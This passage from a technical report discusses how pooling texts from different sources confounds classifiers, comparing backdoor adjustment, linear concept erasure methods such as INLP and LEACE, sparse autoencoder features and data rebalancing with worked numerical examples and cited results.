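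| Source | Positive texts with a distress word | Negative texts with a distress word | Probability of positive, with the word | Probability of positive, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diaries | 80% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Text messages | 50% | 20% | 0.52 | 0.21 |

The word multiplies the odds of a positive label by 4 within each source. But the word is less remarkable in a diary, so a message containing it should rank above a diary sentence containing it. A logistic regression with source indicators captures this by giving messages a higher baseline. Backdoor adjustment removes this difference by averaging over the two sources. Every text with the word then gets a probability of 0.46, and the messages rank too low.

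For example, in a test set with 500 texts from each source and 300 positives in total, the word occurs in 440 texts whether the test alpha is 0.2 or 5. Of those 440 texts, 225 are positive at an alpha of 0.2, but only 165 are at an alpha of 5. The classifier's performance falls as alpha rises, and it would do so after training in either direction.

A classifier trained on balanced data without indicators can avoid part of this problem by using signs of typed text, such as an emoticon, to raise the score of messages. Backdoor adjustment discourages the use of such signs because the indicator already provides the same information during training. This could explain why the tilt is steeper after adjustment than after balancing, although Ding's results do not prove that it does.

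The tilt still matters to users, because a classifier's performance at a hospital would change if the positive notes started to come from a different department. But the change would not depend on which department had more positive notes in the training data, so a stronger adjustment would not be the right remedy.

### Source and task information in the same direction

Ding and colleagues suggest several reasons why embeddings might be harder to adjust, but they tested none of them. In the Llama 2 study, they point out that the embeddings are highly contextual. In a word-presence vector, adjustment can reduce a heading's weight without changing the weight on "heroin", whereas an embedding spreads the heading and "heroin" over the same coordinates.

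This spread does not in itself make adjustment harder. If a developer multiplies every word-presence vector by the same rotation matrix, the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them stay the same, but the vectors become dense and nobody can interpret their coordinates. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty trained on the rotated vectors still makes the same predictions, because its weights can rotate with the data without changing the sum of their squares. Adjustment therefore works equally well before and after the rotation.

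How hard a representation is to adjust depends on the angle between two directions in it. One runs from the average text of one source to the average text of the other, among texts with the same label. The other runs from negative to positive texts within a source. If the two directions are perpendicular, the classifier can ignore the source without losing evidence about the label. The smaller the angle, the more of the evidence about the label also reveals the source, as the distress words do in the example.

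A small angle would probably produce a tilt, because a weight that predicts the label within each source is useful to the classifier even if it also gives one source higher scores. Sentence-BERT's results on cognitive distortion are consistent with this, with almost no reliance and a large tilt. An embedding that places all expressions of distress close together could raise the diaries' scores more than a representation with a separate coordinate for every word would. Testing this directly would require measuring the angles.

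### One adjustment strength for different embeddings

Ding and colleagues also say that v = 10 may affect models of different sizes differently, and that the best value for each is unknown. The share formula for word features gives an idea of how large these effects could be. In that formula, the share of the source's effect that stays in the text weights is s² / (s² + v²). For embeddings, s² becomes half the squared distance between the two sources' average embeddings.

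In its standard form, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scales every embedding to a length of 1. The averages of the two sources can then be at most 2 apart, so s² is at most 2. At v = 10, no more than 2% of the source's effect stays in the text. If the averages are only 0.2 apart, s² is 0.02, and even v = 1 leaves only 2%. This fits the first study, in which Ding and colleagues found similar results with v = 1, 10 and 100, and the near-zero reliance in the thesis.

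Llama 2 embeddings may be much longer. Suppose, for example, that a typical coordinate has a size of about 1 and the two sources' average embeddings differ by 20% of an embedding's length.

| Representation | Length of an embedding | s² | Share left at v = 10 | Share left at v = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02% | below 0.01% |
| Llama 2-7B | 64 | 82 | 45% | 0.8% |
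| Llama 2-13B | 72 | 102 | 51% | 1.0% |
| Llama 2-70B | 91 | 164 | 62% | 1.6% |

With these numbers, the same v gives a strong adjustment for Sentence-BERT and a weak one for Llama 2. This would explain why Llama 2 kept more of its slope on hate speech, and why the 70B model kept the most. It doesn't explain the results on clinical notes, where adjustment worked as well for Llama 2 as for binary unigrams, unless the hospitals' average embeddings are much closer together than those of the hate speech sources. The Llama 2 study does not report the length of the embeddings or the distance between the sources.

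If a low v is the cause, a developer could easily fix the problem by choosing v separately for each representation, for example by simulating shifts within the training data, as Landeiro and Culotta do.

### The limits of a linear classifier

In both 2023 studies, Ding and colleagues suspect that logistic regression is too simple for embeddings. But a linear classifier misses any information that no single direction in the embedding captures, whether it is about the source or the label. This limit can therefore lower the whole AUPRC curve without making it steeper.

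Adjustment is more directly at risk if the same wording means different things in different sources. The source indicator can only add a fixed amount to the log-odds of every text from a source. If "okay" is evidence against a distorted thought in a transcribed diary but means nothing in a text message, no fixed amount can correct for that. A model could handle this case with an extra set of weights for the products of the indicator and the text's coordinates:

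log-odds = β_0 + β · x + γ z + δ · (z x)

Here z is 0 for one source and 1 for the other, and δ contains the differences between the sources' text weights. For Sentence-BERT, δ would add 384 weights to fit on the same few hundred texts. Averaging over the sources could then change the ranking of texts, which it can't do in ordinary backdoor adjustment.

Ding and colleagues propose support vector machines and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, as alternatives to logistic regression. With XGBoost, however, raising v would have no effect, because a tree splits the data at a threshold and so treats an indicator of 10 the same as an indicator of 1. A developer would need another way to make the trees rely more on the indicator than on the text.

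### Overlap between the sources

Adjusting for a confounder normally requires overlap, meaning that every kind of text could have come from every source:

0 < P(Z = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every text x

Backdoor adjustment requires estimating the probability that a text would be positive if it came from each source. For a diary sentence full of "uh" and "um", this includes the probability that a text message with the same wording would be positive. If nobody types such messages, the training data include no examples of them, and the model has to extrapolate from other texts.

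Overlap also helps the classifier divide the weight between the source indicator and the text. Suppose each source has 400 texts, with positive rates of 0.5 in source 0 and 0.1 in source 1, and style identifies the correct source for 90% of them. Then 40 texts from source 0 look like source 1, and about 20 of them are positive, while 40 texts from source 1 look like source 0, and about 4 of them are positive. In these 80 texts, the positive rate follows the actual source rather than the style, so the classifier learns to put the weight on the indicator.

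If the style identifies the source 99.5% of the time, only 4 such texts remain, and about one of them is positive. The labels then provide almost no information about how to divide the weight, so the L2 penalty determines the split. The share formula applies almost exactly, and the choice of v matters most. A low v is therefore particularly bad when overlap is poor.

A richer representation, dense or not, tends to make overlap worse, because additional information can only make the source easier to identify. When a representation has more coordinates than there are training texts, a linear classifier can usually separate the sources perfectly in the training data, even if it has to use meaningless differences. All three Llama 2 models produce vectors with more coordinates than there are clinical notes (800) or hate speech texts (4,000). A binary unigram vector with a vocabulary of several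 thousand words can also have more coordinates than texts, while Sentence-BERT has only 384. Judged by the number of coordinates alone, Sentence-BERT should be the easiest of the three types of representation to adjust.

Neither 2023 study measures how well each representation predicts the source among texts with the same label, so it is unknown whether the embeddings had poorer overlap than the words.

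### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would change one property at a time and train in both directions, so that reliance and tilt can be estimated separately.

| Possible cause | Change to make | Result if the cause is real |
|---|---|---|
| v too low for long embeddings | Set v to the same multiple of the distance between the sources' average embeddings in every representation | Llama 2's reliance on hate speech falls to the level of binary unigrams |
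| Too many coordinates | Reduce every representation to 384 coordinates with a random projection, then rescale v | The remaining differences in reliance shrink |
| Poor overlap | Add an artificial heading that points to the right source in anything from 50% to 100% of the texts | Reliance rises as the heading becomes more accurate, especially when v is low |
| Wording with different meanings in each source | Add the products of the indicator and the text's coordinates | The tilt or the reliance falls |
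| Source and task information in the same direction | Measure the angle between the two directions for each task and representation | Smaller angles go with steeper tilts |

The artificial heading is the cleanest of these tests because it makes the source easier to recognise without changing the evidence about the label. Reducing the number of coordinates is a less clean test. Ding and colleagues considered doing this to make the representations comparable, but warned that it would lose information and that the effects were unclear.

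The experiment would also need more than the five random draws used in the first study. If the reliance measured from one pair of training runs has a standard deviation of 0.014, about 30 draws would reduce the standard error to 0.003, enough to detect differences of about 0.01. The gaps between the adjusted representations on hate speech are roughly that size.

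## Removing source information from fixed representations

Backdoor adjustment changes the weights that a classifier gives to a text's representation, whereas concept erasure changes the representation itself so that a given class of models can no longer predict a chosen attribute from it. A hospital group could erase the source from its embeddings once and then train any number of classifiers on the result. Only the training texts need a recorded source. The best-understood methods work only against linear models, which include the logistic regressions in Ding's tests. Their main weakness appears when source and label are correlated, which is also when the source causes problems for classifiers.

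### Iterative nullspace projection

A linear classifier multiplies an embedding by a vector of weights, w. It can't detect any difference between two embeddings that is perpendicular to w. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, built an erasure method on this fact, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the source from the embeddings, and call its weights w.
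2. Remove the part of each embedding that lies along w: x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w.
3. Train a new source classifier on the changed embeddings and remove its direction as well.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common source.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions in an embedding can reveal the source. With two sources, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe word vectors, with gender as the attribute. A linear classifier could at first perfectly separate male-associated words from female-associated ones, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%.

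INLP tends to remove more than it needs to. In an experiment with parts of speech in BERT embeddings, *LEACE* (2023) reports that 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than guessing. A single step of a newer method removed 17 dimensions and left the classifier no better than guessing. One reason, according to *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), is that INLP's own classifier put some weight on features other than the attribute, even in a setup designed to favour INLP, and the projection removes those features too.

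A two-dimensional example shows how large this effect can be. It uses the same two equal sources, with positive rates of 0.5 and 0.1. The first coordinate carries the task evidence. It has a mean of 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative texts, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second carries the style and is −1 for every text from source 0 and 1 for every text from source 1.

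The first source classifier uses the second coordinate, so INLP sets that coordinate to zero. But source 0 has more positive texts, so the first coordinate averages 0 there and −0.8 in source 1, and it still predicts the source a little. The second round therefore removes the first coordinate too, which leaves nothing to predict the label with. A real embedding has hundreds of dimensions and would lose less, but INLP would still remove some information about the label because that information also helps predict the source.

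### LEACE

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, reaches the same goal in one step. *LEACE* proves that linear models can predict nothing about the source exactly when the average embedding is the same in every source. An equivalent condition is that the embedding and the source have zero covariance:

Cov(X, Z) = 0

The average of a linear score over a group of texts equals the score of the group's average embedding. If the sources have the same average embedding, every linear score has the same average in each source, and a linear model trained to predict the source can't do better than a constant guess.

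Several projections satisfy this condition. Projecting away the difference between the two sources' average embeddings is one of them. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that this single projection protected gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the embedding space less. LEACE chooses the projection that moves the embeddings as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance:

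r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that its dimensions are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. P keeps only the component along W Cov(X, Z), the direction in which the whitened embeddings covary with the source, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the resulting component from the original embedding.

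For two sources it simplifies to

r(x) = x − [ a·(x − μ) / (a·c) ] c

where c is Cov(X, Z) and a is the inverse of the embeddings' covariance matrix times c. These are the weights of a linear regression that predicts the source from the embedding. LEACE thus subtracts a multiple of the difference between the sources, and the more clearly the regression assigns a text to one source, the larger the multiple.

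In the example, c is (−0.2, 0.5), a is (0, 0.5) and a·c is 0.25. The formula therefore subtracts (−0.4, 1) times the second coordinate:

r(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + 0.4 x_2, 0)

| Group | Average before | Average after, first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Source 0, positive | (1, −1) | 0.6 |
| Source 0, negative | (−1, −1) | −1.4 |
| Source 1, positive | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Source 1, negative | (−1, 1) | −0.6 |

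Both sources now average −0.4 when weighted by the positive rates, as the condition requires. A perpendicular projection along c would keep the same information but move the embeddings farther, by a mean squared distance of 1.39 instead of 1.16.

### The loss of task signal

Setting the second coordinate to zero would have removed the style and kept the label intact. LEACE can't stop there, because the sources would still have different averages in the first coordinate. It has to cancel a difference that exists only because source 0 has more positive texts. It does so by placing every text from source 1 higher than a text from source 0 with the same label, by

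shift = (p_0 − p_1) × d

where p_0 and p_1 are the training positive rates and d is the distance between positive and negative texts. In the example the shift is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when label and source are correlated, no linear eraser can produce embeddings with all three of these properties: the same average for every source, the same average for every source among texts with the same label, and a usable linear signal for the label. LEACE ensures the first property, so it must either lose the label signal or leave the source visible among texts with the same label.

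When a classifier faces a confounding shift, this results in overcorrection. The table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve for the example.

| Input to the classifier | Positive rates as in training | Positive rates swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Both original coordinates | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| After LEACE | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| First coordinate only | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The classifier trained on the erased embedding does worst when the sources' positive rates stay the same and best when they are swapped. Its performance depends on these rates as much as the ordinary classifier's does, but in the opposite direction. In Ding's tests, such a classifier would have a positive robustness slope after training at an alpha below 1 and a negative one after training at an alpha above 1. Backdoor adjustment with a high strength instead moves the second coordinate's weight to the source indicator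 and leaves the first coordinate's weight unchanged, which gives the results in the bottom row.

Erasing source information removes more label information when source and label are more strongly correlated. If every text from source 0 is positive and every text from source 1 is negative, erasure gives both groups the same average representation, and no linear signal for the label remains. Using LEACE to erase government membership in text representations from the 36th Canadian Parliament would also erase party.

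*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) describes a test in which the attribute to be erased was a pair of exclamation marks at the end of a sentence. The BERT model had never seen these marks in training, so erasing them should not have affected its performance on the task. But earlier erasure methods did reduce its performance, and the damage increased with the correlation between the marks and the task labels in the data used to fit the eraser.

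The loss can also be small. *LEACE* reports an experiment in which a classifier predicts people's professions from BERT embeddings of their short biographies. Erasing gender lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in the share of correctly recognised members of a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After the classifier was refitted on the erased embeddings, however, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap went back up to 0.158. Erasure had equalised the genders' average embeddings across all professions combined, but the averages could still differ within a single profession, and a refitted classifier could learn from those differences. The refitted results are the relevant ones for anyone who trains a new classifier on erased hospital notes.

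### Erasing the source within each label

The natural remedy is to remove only the differences between sources that remain among texts with the same label. Ravfogel and colleagues already used a version of this in INLP, training the attribute classifier in each round only on examples from one randomly chosen class of the main task. In the two-dimensional example, this procedure removes the second coordinate in the first round and nothing in the next, so the first coordinate remains.

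He and colleagues built the same idea into LEACE. Their variant, TC-LEACE, calculates the covariance between embedding and attribute separately for positive and negative examples, then removes both of the resulting directions. It applies the same formula to every new example, so it doesn't need the example's label.

They tested it on embeddings of 19,237 chest radiographs rather than texts, but the method uses only the vectors. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. The table gives areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve for new patients, using embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder for chest radiographs.

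| Model and target | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Small neural network, pneumothorax | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Linear model, tube, same diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Better of the two models, tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear model's performance by 0.176, and TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of that loss without making the tube noticeably easier to detect. Most of the loss under LEACE came from pairs of images that differed in both diagnosis and whether a tube was present, as the shift formula predicts. On the original embeddings, the linear model ranked an image with both a pneumothorax and a tube above an image with neither in 95% of pairs. This fell to 61% after LEACE and 89% after TC-LEACE.

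The benefit of TC-LEACE over LEACE depends on a strong correlation between the two attributes. He and colleagues repeated the comparison on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly correlated. In the most strongly correlated third of pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss from pairs of images that differed in both attributes. In the weakest third it performed very slightly worse than LEACE, and the average gain over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The positive rates in the drug abuse corpus are much closer together than those of the radiographs, so the choice between the two methods should matter less there than in Ding's more extreme simulations.

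TC-LEACE also needs enough examples of every combination of source and label. Only about 100 images per training run had a tube but no pneumothorax. Among images without a pneumothorax, the linear model detected the tube better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). One of Ding's training sets has only 40 positive texts from the lower-rate source, which would be very little data for estimating a direction in 384 or 4,096 dimensions.

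Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to protect the label directly. Their method, SPLICE, equalises the sources' average embeddings as LEACE does, but adds a second condition. The covariance between embedding and label has to stay the same:

Cov(r(X), Z) = 0 and Cov(r(X), Y) = Cov(X, Y)

They also prove that all projections that remove the same direction lead to the same predictions if the developer then refits a linear classifier without a penalty. SPLICE and LEACE remove the same direction, so choosing between them can change the predictions only if the developer refits the classifier with a penalty or keeps the existing one.

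The classifiers in Ding's studies have an L2 penalty, so the difference could matter there. Holstege and colleagues ran one test that is close to the pooled-source problem. A classifier had to recognise toxic comments in English, German and French, and a comment's language was correlated with its label in training but not in testing. In a second test, the label was whether a biography described a professor, and the attribute was gender. When the correlation was strong, SPLICE gave higher accuracy than LEACE on both tasks after refitting with an L2 penalty. This was true overall and for the combination of label and attribute with the lowest accuracy. But on the radiographs, He and colleagues found that SPLICE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for refitted linear models. Because SPLICE equalises the overall averages, it also has to leave the source detectable among texts with the same label.

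Another method, whitening, needs no source labels. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that linear classifiers favour directions in which the embeddings vary a lot, a tendency the L2 penalty encourages. If the sources differ greatly in style, the direction that separates them may be one of these. Whitening removes this advantage by giving every direction the same variance. It improved robustness on standard benchmarks, also in combination with other methods. But it can't make the classifier ignore the source, because a whitened embedding still contains all the source information, and using that information still helps predict the training labels.

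### Deconfounded text embeddings

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test of erasing source information from text embeddings in *The Medium Is Not the Message*. They used LEACE to erase information about source or language from the embeddings of ten models, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and measured how well the embeddings then grouped and matched texts by content.

In the first set of tasks, they pooled American newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills and executive orders, all labelled with the same 21 policy topics, and used the k-means algorithm to sort the texts into 21 clusters. Purity is the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. In the second set, each text had a partner about the same court case from another source or in another language. Recall@1 is the share of texts whose nearest neighbour is their partner. Each cell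 gives the score before and after erasure.

| Pooled texts | Measure | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Multilingual E5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspapers | purity | 0.346 → 0.507 | 0.224 → 0.373 |
| Executive orders and newspapers | purity | 0.329 → 0.463 | 0.273 → 0.283 |
| All three sources | purity | 0.269 → 0.411 | 0.211 → 0.297 |
| US Supreme Court cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | recall@1 | 0.231 → 0.313 | 0.209 → 0.381 |
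| US Supreme Court cases, Oyez and Wikipedia | recall@1 | 0.623 → 0.747 | 0.489 → 0.792 |
| Swiss court cases, German and Italian | recall@1 | 0.003 → 0.023 | 0.175 → 0.826 |

Erasure improved nearly every score for all ten models. The gains were largest where a single direction accounted for much of the variation between embeddings. For German and French summaries of Swiss cases, that direction separated the two languages almost perfectly. Fan and colleagues attribute such separation partly to how developers train encoders. Each batch often comes from a single source, so training does little to bring texts from different sources close together.

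They also found that an eraser fitted to the bills and newspapers, or to the court cases, did not lower the scores of two embedding models on standard search and similarity benchmarks. Removing one direction out of 384 evidently does little harm to unrelated tasks. However, the benchmarks don't measure the loss described above, which affects tasks whose labels are correlated with the source.

The gains in clustering probably overstate what a classifier would gain. K-means weights all directions equally, so a large difference between sources dominates its clusters even if that difference has nothing to do with the topic. A logistic regression can give such a direction a weight of zero, and does so when the source doesn't help to predict the label. Erasing source information can help the classifier only when the source is correlated with the label, but then it also removes task signal. Label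 rates didn't change between training and use in these tests, so the tests don't measure robustness to a confounding shift.

Fan and colleagues also fitted the eraser to the same texts they then clustered or searched. The sources' averages are exactly equal on those texts but only approximately equal on new ones. According to He and colleagues, the remaining squared difference grows with the ratio of dimensions to texts used for fitting. With 800 clinical notes, that ratio is 0.48 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 5.1 for the smallest Llama 2 model. Erasing the hospital from Llama 2 embeddings would therefore require many more notes, although they would need only a source, not a label.

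The number of sources and the number of texts from each also matter. When Fan and colleagues tried to erase outlet information from representations of English news articles, retrieval did not improve, because the articles came from dozens of outlets and many outlets supplied only a few. They suggest first merging similar outlets into broader groups. Records from a network of many small clinics would pose the same problem.

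### What nonlinear models can recover

A nonlinear model can still identify the source of embeddings when the average embedding is the same for every source. If the embeddings from one hospital form a ring around those from another, both groups can have the same average even though a curved boundary separates them perfectly. After the 35 rounds of INLP that reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, a neural network with one hidden layer still identified the gender associations of words with 85.0% accuracy.

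The photographs of faces gave a similar result with newer encoders. After LEACE, linear models predicted the erased attribute of new images with an average area under the curve of only 0.54 to 0.55 across encoders, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Linear erasure therefore does little to stop a nonlinear classifier from using the attribute. In the table of radiograph results, erasure also reduced the neural network's diagnostic accuracy very little.

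This weakness does not harm a logistic regression on frozen embeddings. It would matter if a developer replaced the logistic regression with a combination of decision trees, as Ding and colleagues suggest, or fine-tuned the encoder after erasure.

Nonlinear erasers vary in reliability. One, LEOPARD, matches the whole distribution of the groups' embeddings instead of only their averages. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that LEOPARD reduced probing accuracy to near chance in some configurations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the guarantees of earlier nonlinear methods as limited and proposes a method that trains an encoder to be independent of the attribute. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a method that maps the members of one group precisely onto those of the other, so that no model can distinguish them.

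Even perfect erasure does not remove the conflict with the label. He and colleagues prove a second version of their result that holds for any kind of model. If positive rates differ between sources and the erased embedding is completely independent of the source, any label information the embedding keeps must come with information about the source among texts with the same label. A stronger eraser with the same target would therefore still overcorrect.

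### Sparse autoencoder features

All of these methods leave a person unable to check what they removed, because no coordinate of a dense embedding has a meaning of its own. A sparse autoencoder is meant to supply coordinates that do. It is a small neural network that rewrites an internal vector x of a language model as a much longer vector f, and then reconstructs x from it:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

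x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most entries of f at zero, either through a penalty or a fixed limit on the number of active entries. Researchers call the entries of f latents or features. Ideally, each one responds to a single thing that a person can name, such as female pronouns. f would then combine the readable coordinates of a word-presence vector with the information about context and synonyms that an embedding captures.

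Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to make a classifier generalise better. In their method, SHIFT, a person inspects the features that influence the classifier and sets to zero those they judge irrelevant to the task. For pooled hospital notes, the person might remove features for a section heading or an export format and keep those for drug names.

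Unlike erasure and backdoor adjustment, this approach can work when label and confounder coincide completely in the training data, because the distinction comes from a person's knowledge instead of from counterexamples. The standard test uses this case. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes a biased training set that contains only male professors and female nurses, and a balanced set that contains all four combinations. A classifier trained on the biased set can learn gender in place of profession, and LEACE would leave no linear signal for profession in that set.

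The test is called spurious correlation removal and belongs to *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. It runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier for profession on the biased set.
2. Identify the N latents that most strongly encode gender, and set them to zero.
3. Without retraining, measure the classifier's accuracy on balanced data.
4. Express the improvement as a share of the gap between the biased classifier and one trained on balanced data.

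If the biased classifier gets 60%, the one trained on balanced data gets 90% and the repaired one gets 75%, the score is 0.5. A high score requires an autoencoder that represents gender in a few latents that don't also represent profession. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), *SAEBench* uses two datasets and values of N from 2 to 500, with 10 as the standard choice.

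### Results for and against sparse features

An autoencoder's score on spurious correlation removal depends heavily on how developers train it. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions trained end to end, that is, to preserve the language model's output. The two kinds disturbed the language model's predictions about equally, but the end-to-end versions scored notably lower. Developers therefore can't choose an autoencoder for this purpose by how well it preserves the model's predictions.

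Other changes to training have helped somewhat. *Aligned Training* (2026) tested a new training method on autoencoders with about 65,000 latents. The method beat the standard one at every sparsity level on Pythia 160M, a small language model, but had mixed results on the larger Gemma 2 2B. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combined eight autoencoders and removed the top 20 gender features for four pairs of professions. Simply pooling independently trained autoencoders did not work well on this test, although the ensembles matched or beat single autoencoders on most other measures.

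Small differences between such scores mean little. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks are too noisy to distinguish designs, and replaces language model data with synthetic data whose true features are known. On this data, the design with the most accurate reconstruction did not have the best features. The synthetic tests also reproduced the finding that classifiers trained on sparse features tend to perform poorly, which counts against the whole approach.

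Sparse features may be less robust to new data than their readability suggests. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders perform poorly on out-of-distribution data and suggests that the usual training may encourage them to learn shortcuts of their own. Masking during training improved scores on spurious correlation removal or left them about the same. If the usual training does encourage shortcuts, an autoencoder trained on one collection of texts could represent a new hospital's notes with features whose labels no longer describe them accurately.

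Gender is also an easier confounder to isolate than a hospital's style. In a biography, gender shows in names, pronouns and a few other words, and 10 or 20 latents may cover most of it. As the experiments with web datasets suggest, a hospital's style includes layout, abbreviations, headings and phrasing, which could occupy hundreds of latents. If a reviewer missed some of them, the classifier would still have enough cues to recognise the hospital. Zeroing every suspicious latent would remove task evidence along with the source information.

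Readable features also don't resolve how to handle evidence related to both the task and the source. In the earlier example with diaries and text messages, keeping a latent for words of distress would favour the diaries and removing it would discard task evidence, just as with a dense embedding. With sparse features, however, a person can see the choice. Fan and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders one step earlier, to find confounders that nobody has recorded, such as an unreported change in how a collection was assembled. Once a person has confirmed such a feature, it could serve as the source label that LEACE and backdoor adjustment require.

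## Rebalancing the data and retraining the encoder

Developers can change the training data so that the source no longer predicts the label, or change the encoder so that its output contains less information about the source. Backdoor adjustment and erasure change neither the training texts nor the encoder. The methods below need the source of every training text, but not of new texts.

| Method | Input | Operation | Output |
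|---|---|---|---|
| DistMatch | texts with labels and sources | adds positive texts to the source with the lower positive rate and removes negative ones | a training set with equal positive rates |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation (GDRO) | texts divided into groups | minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss | a fine-tuned network |
| Domain-adversarial training (DANN) | texts with labels and sources | trains the encoder against a source classifier | a fine-tuned network |
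| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | texts with labels and sources | penalises the distance between the sources' average embeddings | a fine-tuned network |
| TAPER and DAPPER | one network fine-tuned on labels, another on sources | subtracts the second network's weight changes from the first network | an edited network |
| Weight masking | a network trained on labels, and weight changes from training on the confounder | sets the weights most closely tied to the confounder to zero | an edited network |

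### Equal positive rates in every source

Ding proposed DistMatch, which works as follows for two sources:

1. Leave the source with the higher positive rate unchanged.
2. Add positive texts to the other source until its positive rate would be the same at its original size.
3. Remove negative texts from that source at random until it is back to its original size.

In the training set with 400 texts from each source, 200 texts from source 0 and 40 from source 1 are positive. DistMatch adds 160 positive texts to source 1 and removes 160 of its 360 negative ones. Both positive rates are then 0.5, so the training alpha is 1. The new set keeps 640 of the 800 original texts, while subsampling keeps 160.

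Several techniques can supply the additional positive texts. Resampling copies existing texts, so each of the 40 positive texts occurs five times on average. Easy Data Augmentation (EDA) edits about 10% of a text's words by replacing words with synonyms, inserting synonyms, swapping words or deleting words at random. An edit can make the label wrong. For example, deleting "denies" from "Patient denies heroin" leaves a note that appears to record heroin use.

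Mixup combines the vectors and labels of two texts, i and j:

x_new = m x_i + (1 − m) x_j

y_new = m y_i + (1 − m) y_j

Here m is a random number between 0 and 1. A mixture of a positive and a negative text has a fractional label.

These techniques do little for accuracy on their own. In an earlier test where the data sources did not change, BERT's AUPRC on the two rarest types of cognitive distortion rose from 0.214 to 0.228 with EDA and to 0.229 with the best mixup setting. Adding texts written by GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, lowered the AUPRC to about 0.15. GPT-2 generated "They don't talk to me anymore", for instance, as an example of catastrophizing.

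### Rebalancing with logistic regression

With logistic regression, DistMatch improved the average worst-case score for both representations. The table compares DistMatch with backdoor adjustment. Reliance is calculated from the slopes, as in the analysis of backdoor adjustment, and its absolute values are averaged over the three tasks.

| Representation and method | Reliance | Best case | Worst case |
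|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, unadjusted | 0.108 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Sentence-BERT, DistMatch with mixup | 0.014 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Sentence-BERT, backdoor adjustment | 0.006 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Binary unigrams, unadjusted | 0.112 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Binary unigrams, DistMatch with mixup | 0.053 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Binary unigrams, backdoor adjustment | 0.013 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

DistMatch removed most of the reliance with Sentence-BERT but only about half of it with binary unigrams. Resampling gave almost the same results as mixup. Dense embeddings were therefore easier to correct than word features in this test, although Ding and colleagues' first study gave the opposite impression.

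The number of coordinates may explain the difference. A classifier with thousands of word coordinates can fit 40 repeated positive texts through the unusual words in them. It can then keep its negative weights on the source's common style, so it will still rank new positive texts from that source too low. Sentence-BERT has only 384 coordinates, which makes it harder for a classifier to fit the repeated texts individually. Ding did not test this explanation.

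With Sentence-BERT, rephrasing by a large language model worked less well than mixup. Its worst-case scores for the two training directions were 0.65 and 0.81, compared with 0.69 and 0.83 for mixup. Ding asked Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, for ten rephrasings of each of the 800 texts in a cognitive distortion training set. The model returned nothing usable for 37 texts, in 24 cases because it declined the request.

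A BERT classifier trained on original texts gave nearly half of the rephrased positive texts very low probabilities of being positive, so many of them may no longer express a distorted thought. Another classifier could easily distinguish rephrased texts from originals. Since DistMatch adds texts only to the positive class of one source, a classifier trained on the rebalanced data could learn to treat signs of machine rephrasing as evidence of a positive label.

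### Rebalancing with RoBERTa

For fine-tuned RoBERTa, Ding compared DistMatch with expanding the data fourfold. The expansion generates four new examples from every training text, so it leaves the sources' positive rates roughly unchanged. The table shows averages over three tasks and two training directions.

| Training data | Mean absolute slope | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.168 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
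| DistMatch, mixup | 0.080 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| DistMatch, resampling | 0.070 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
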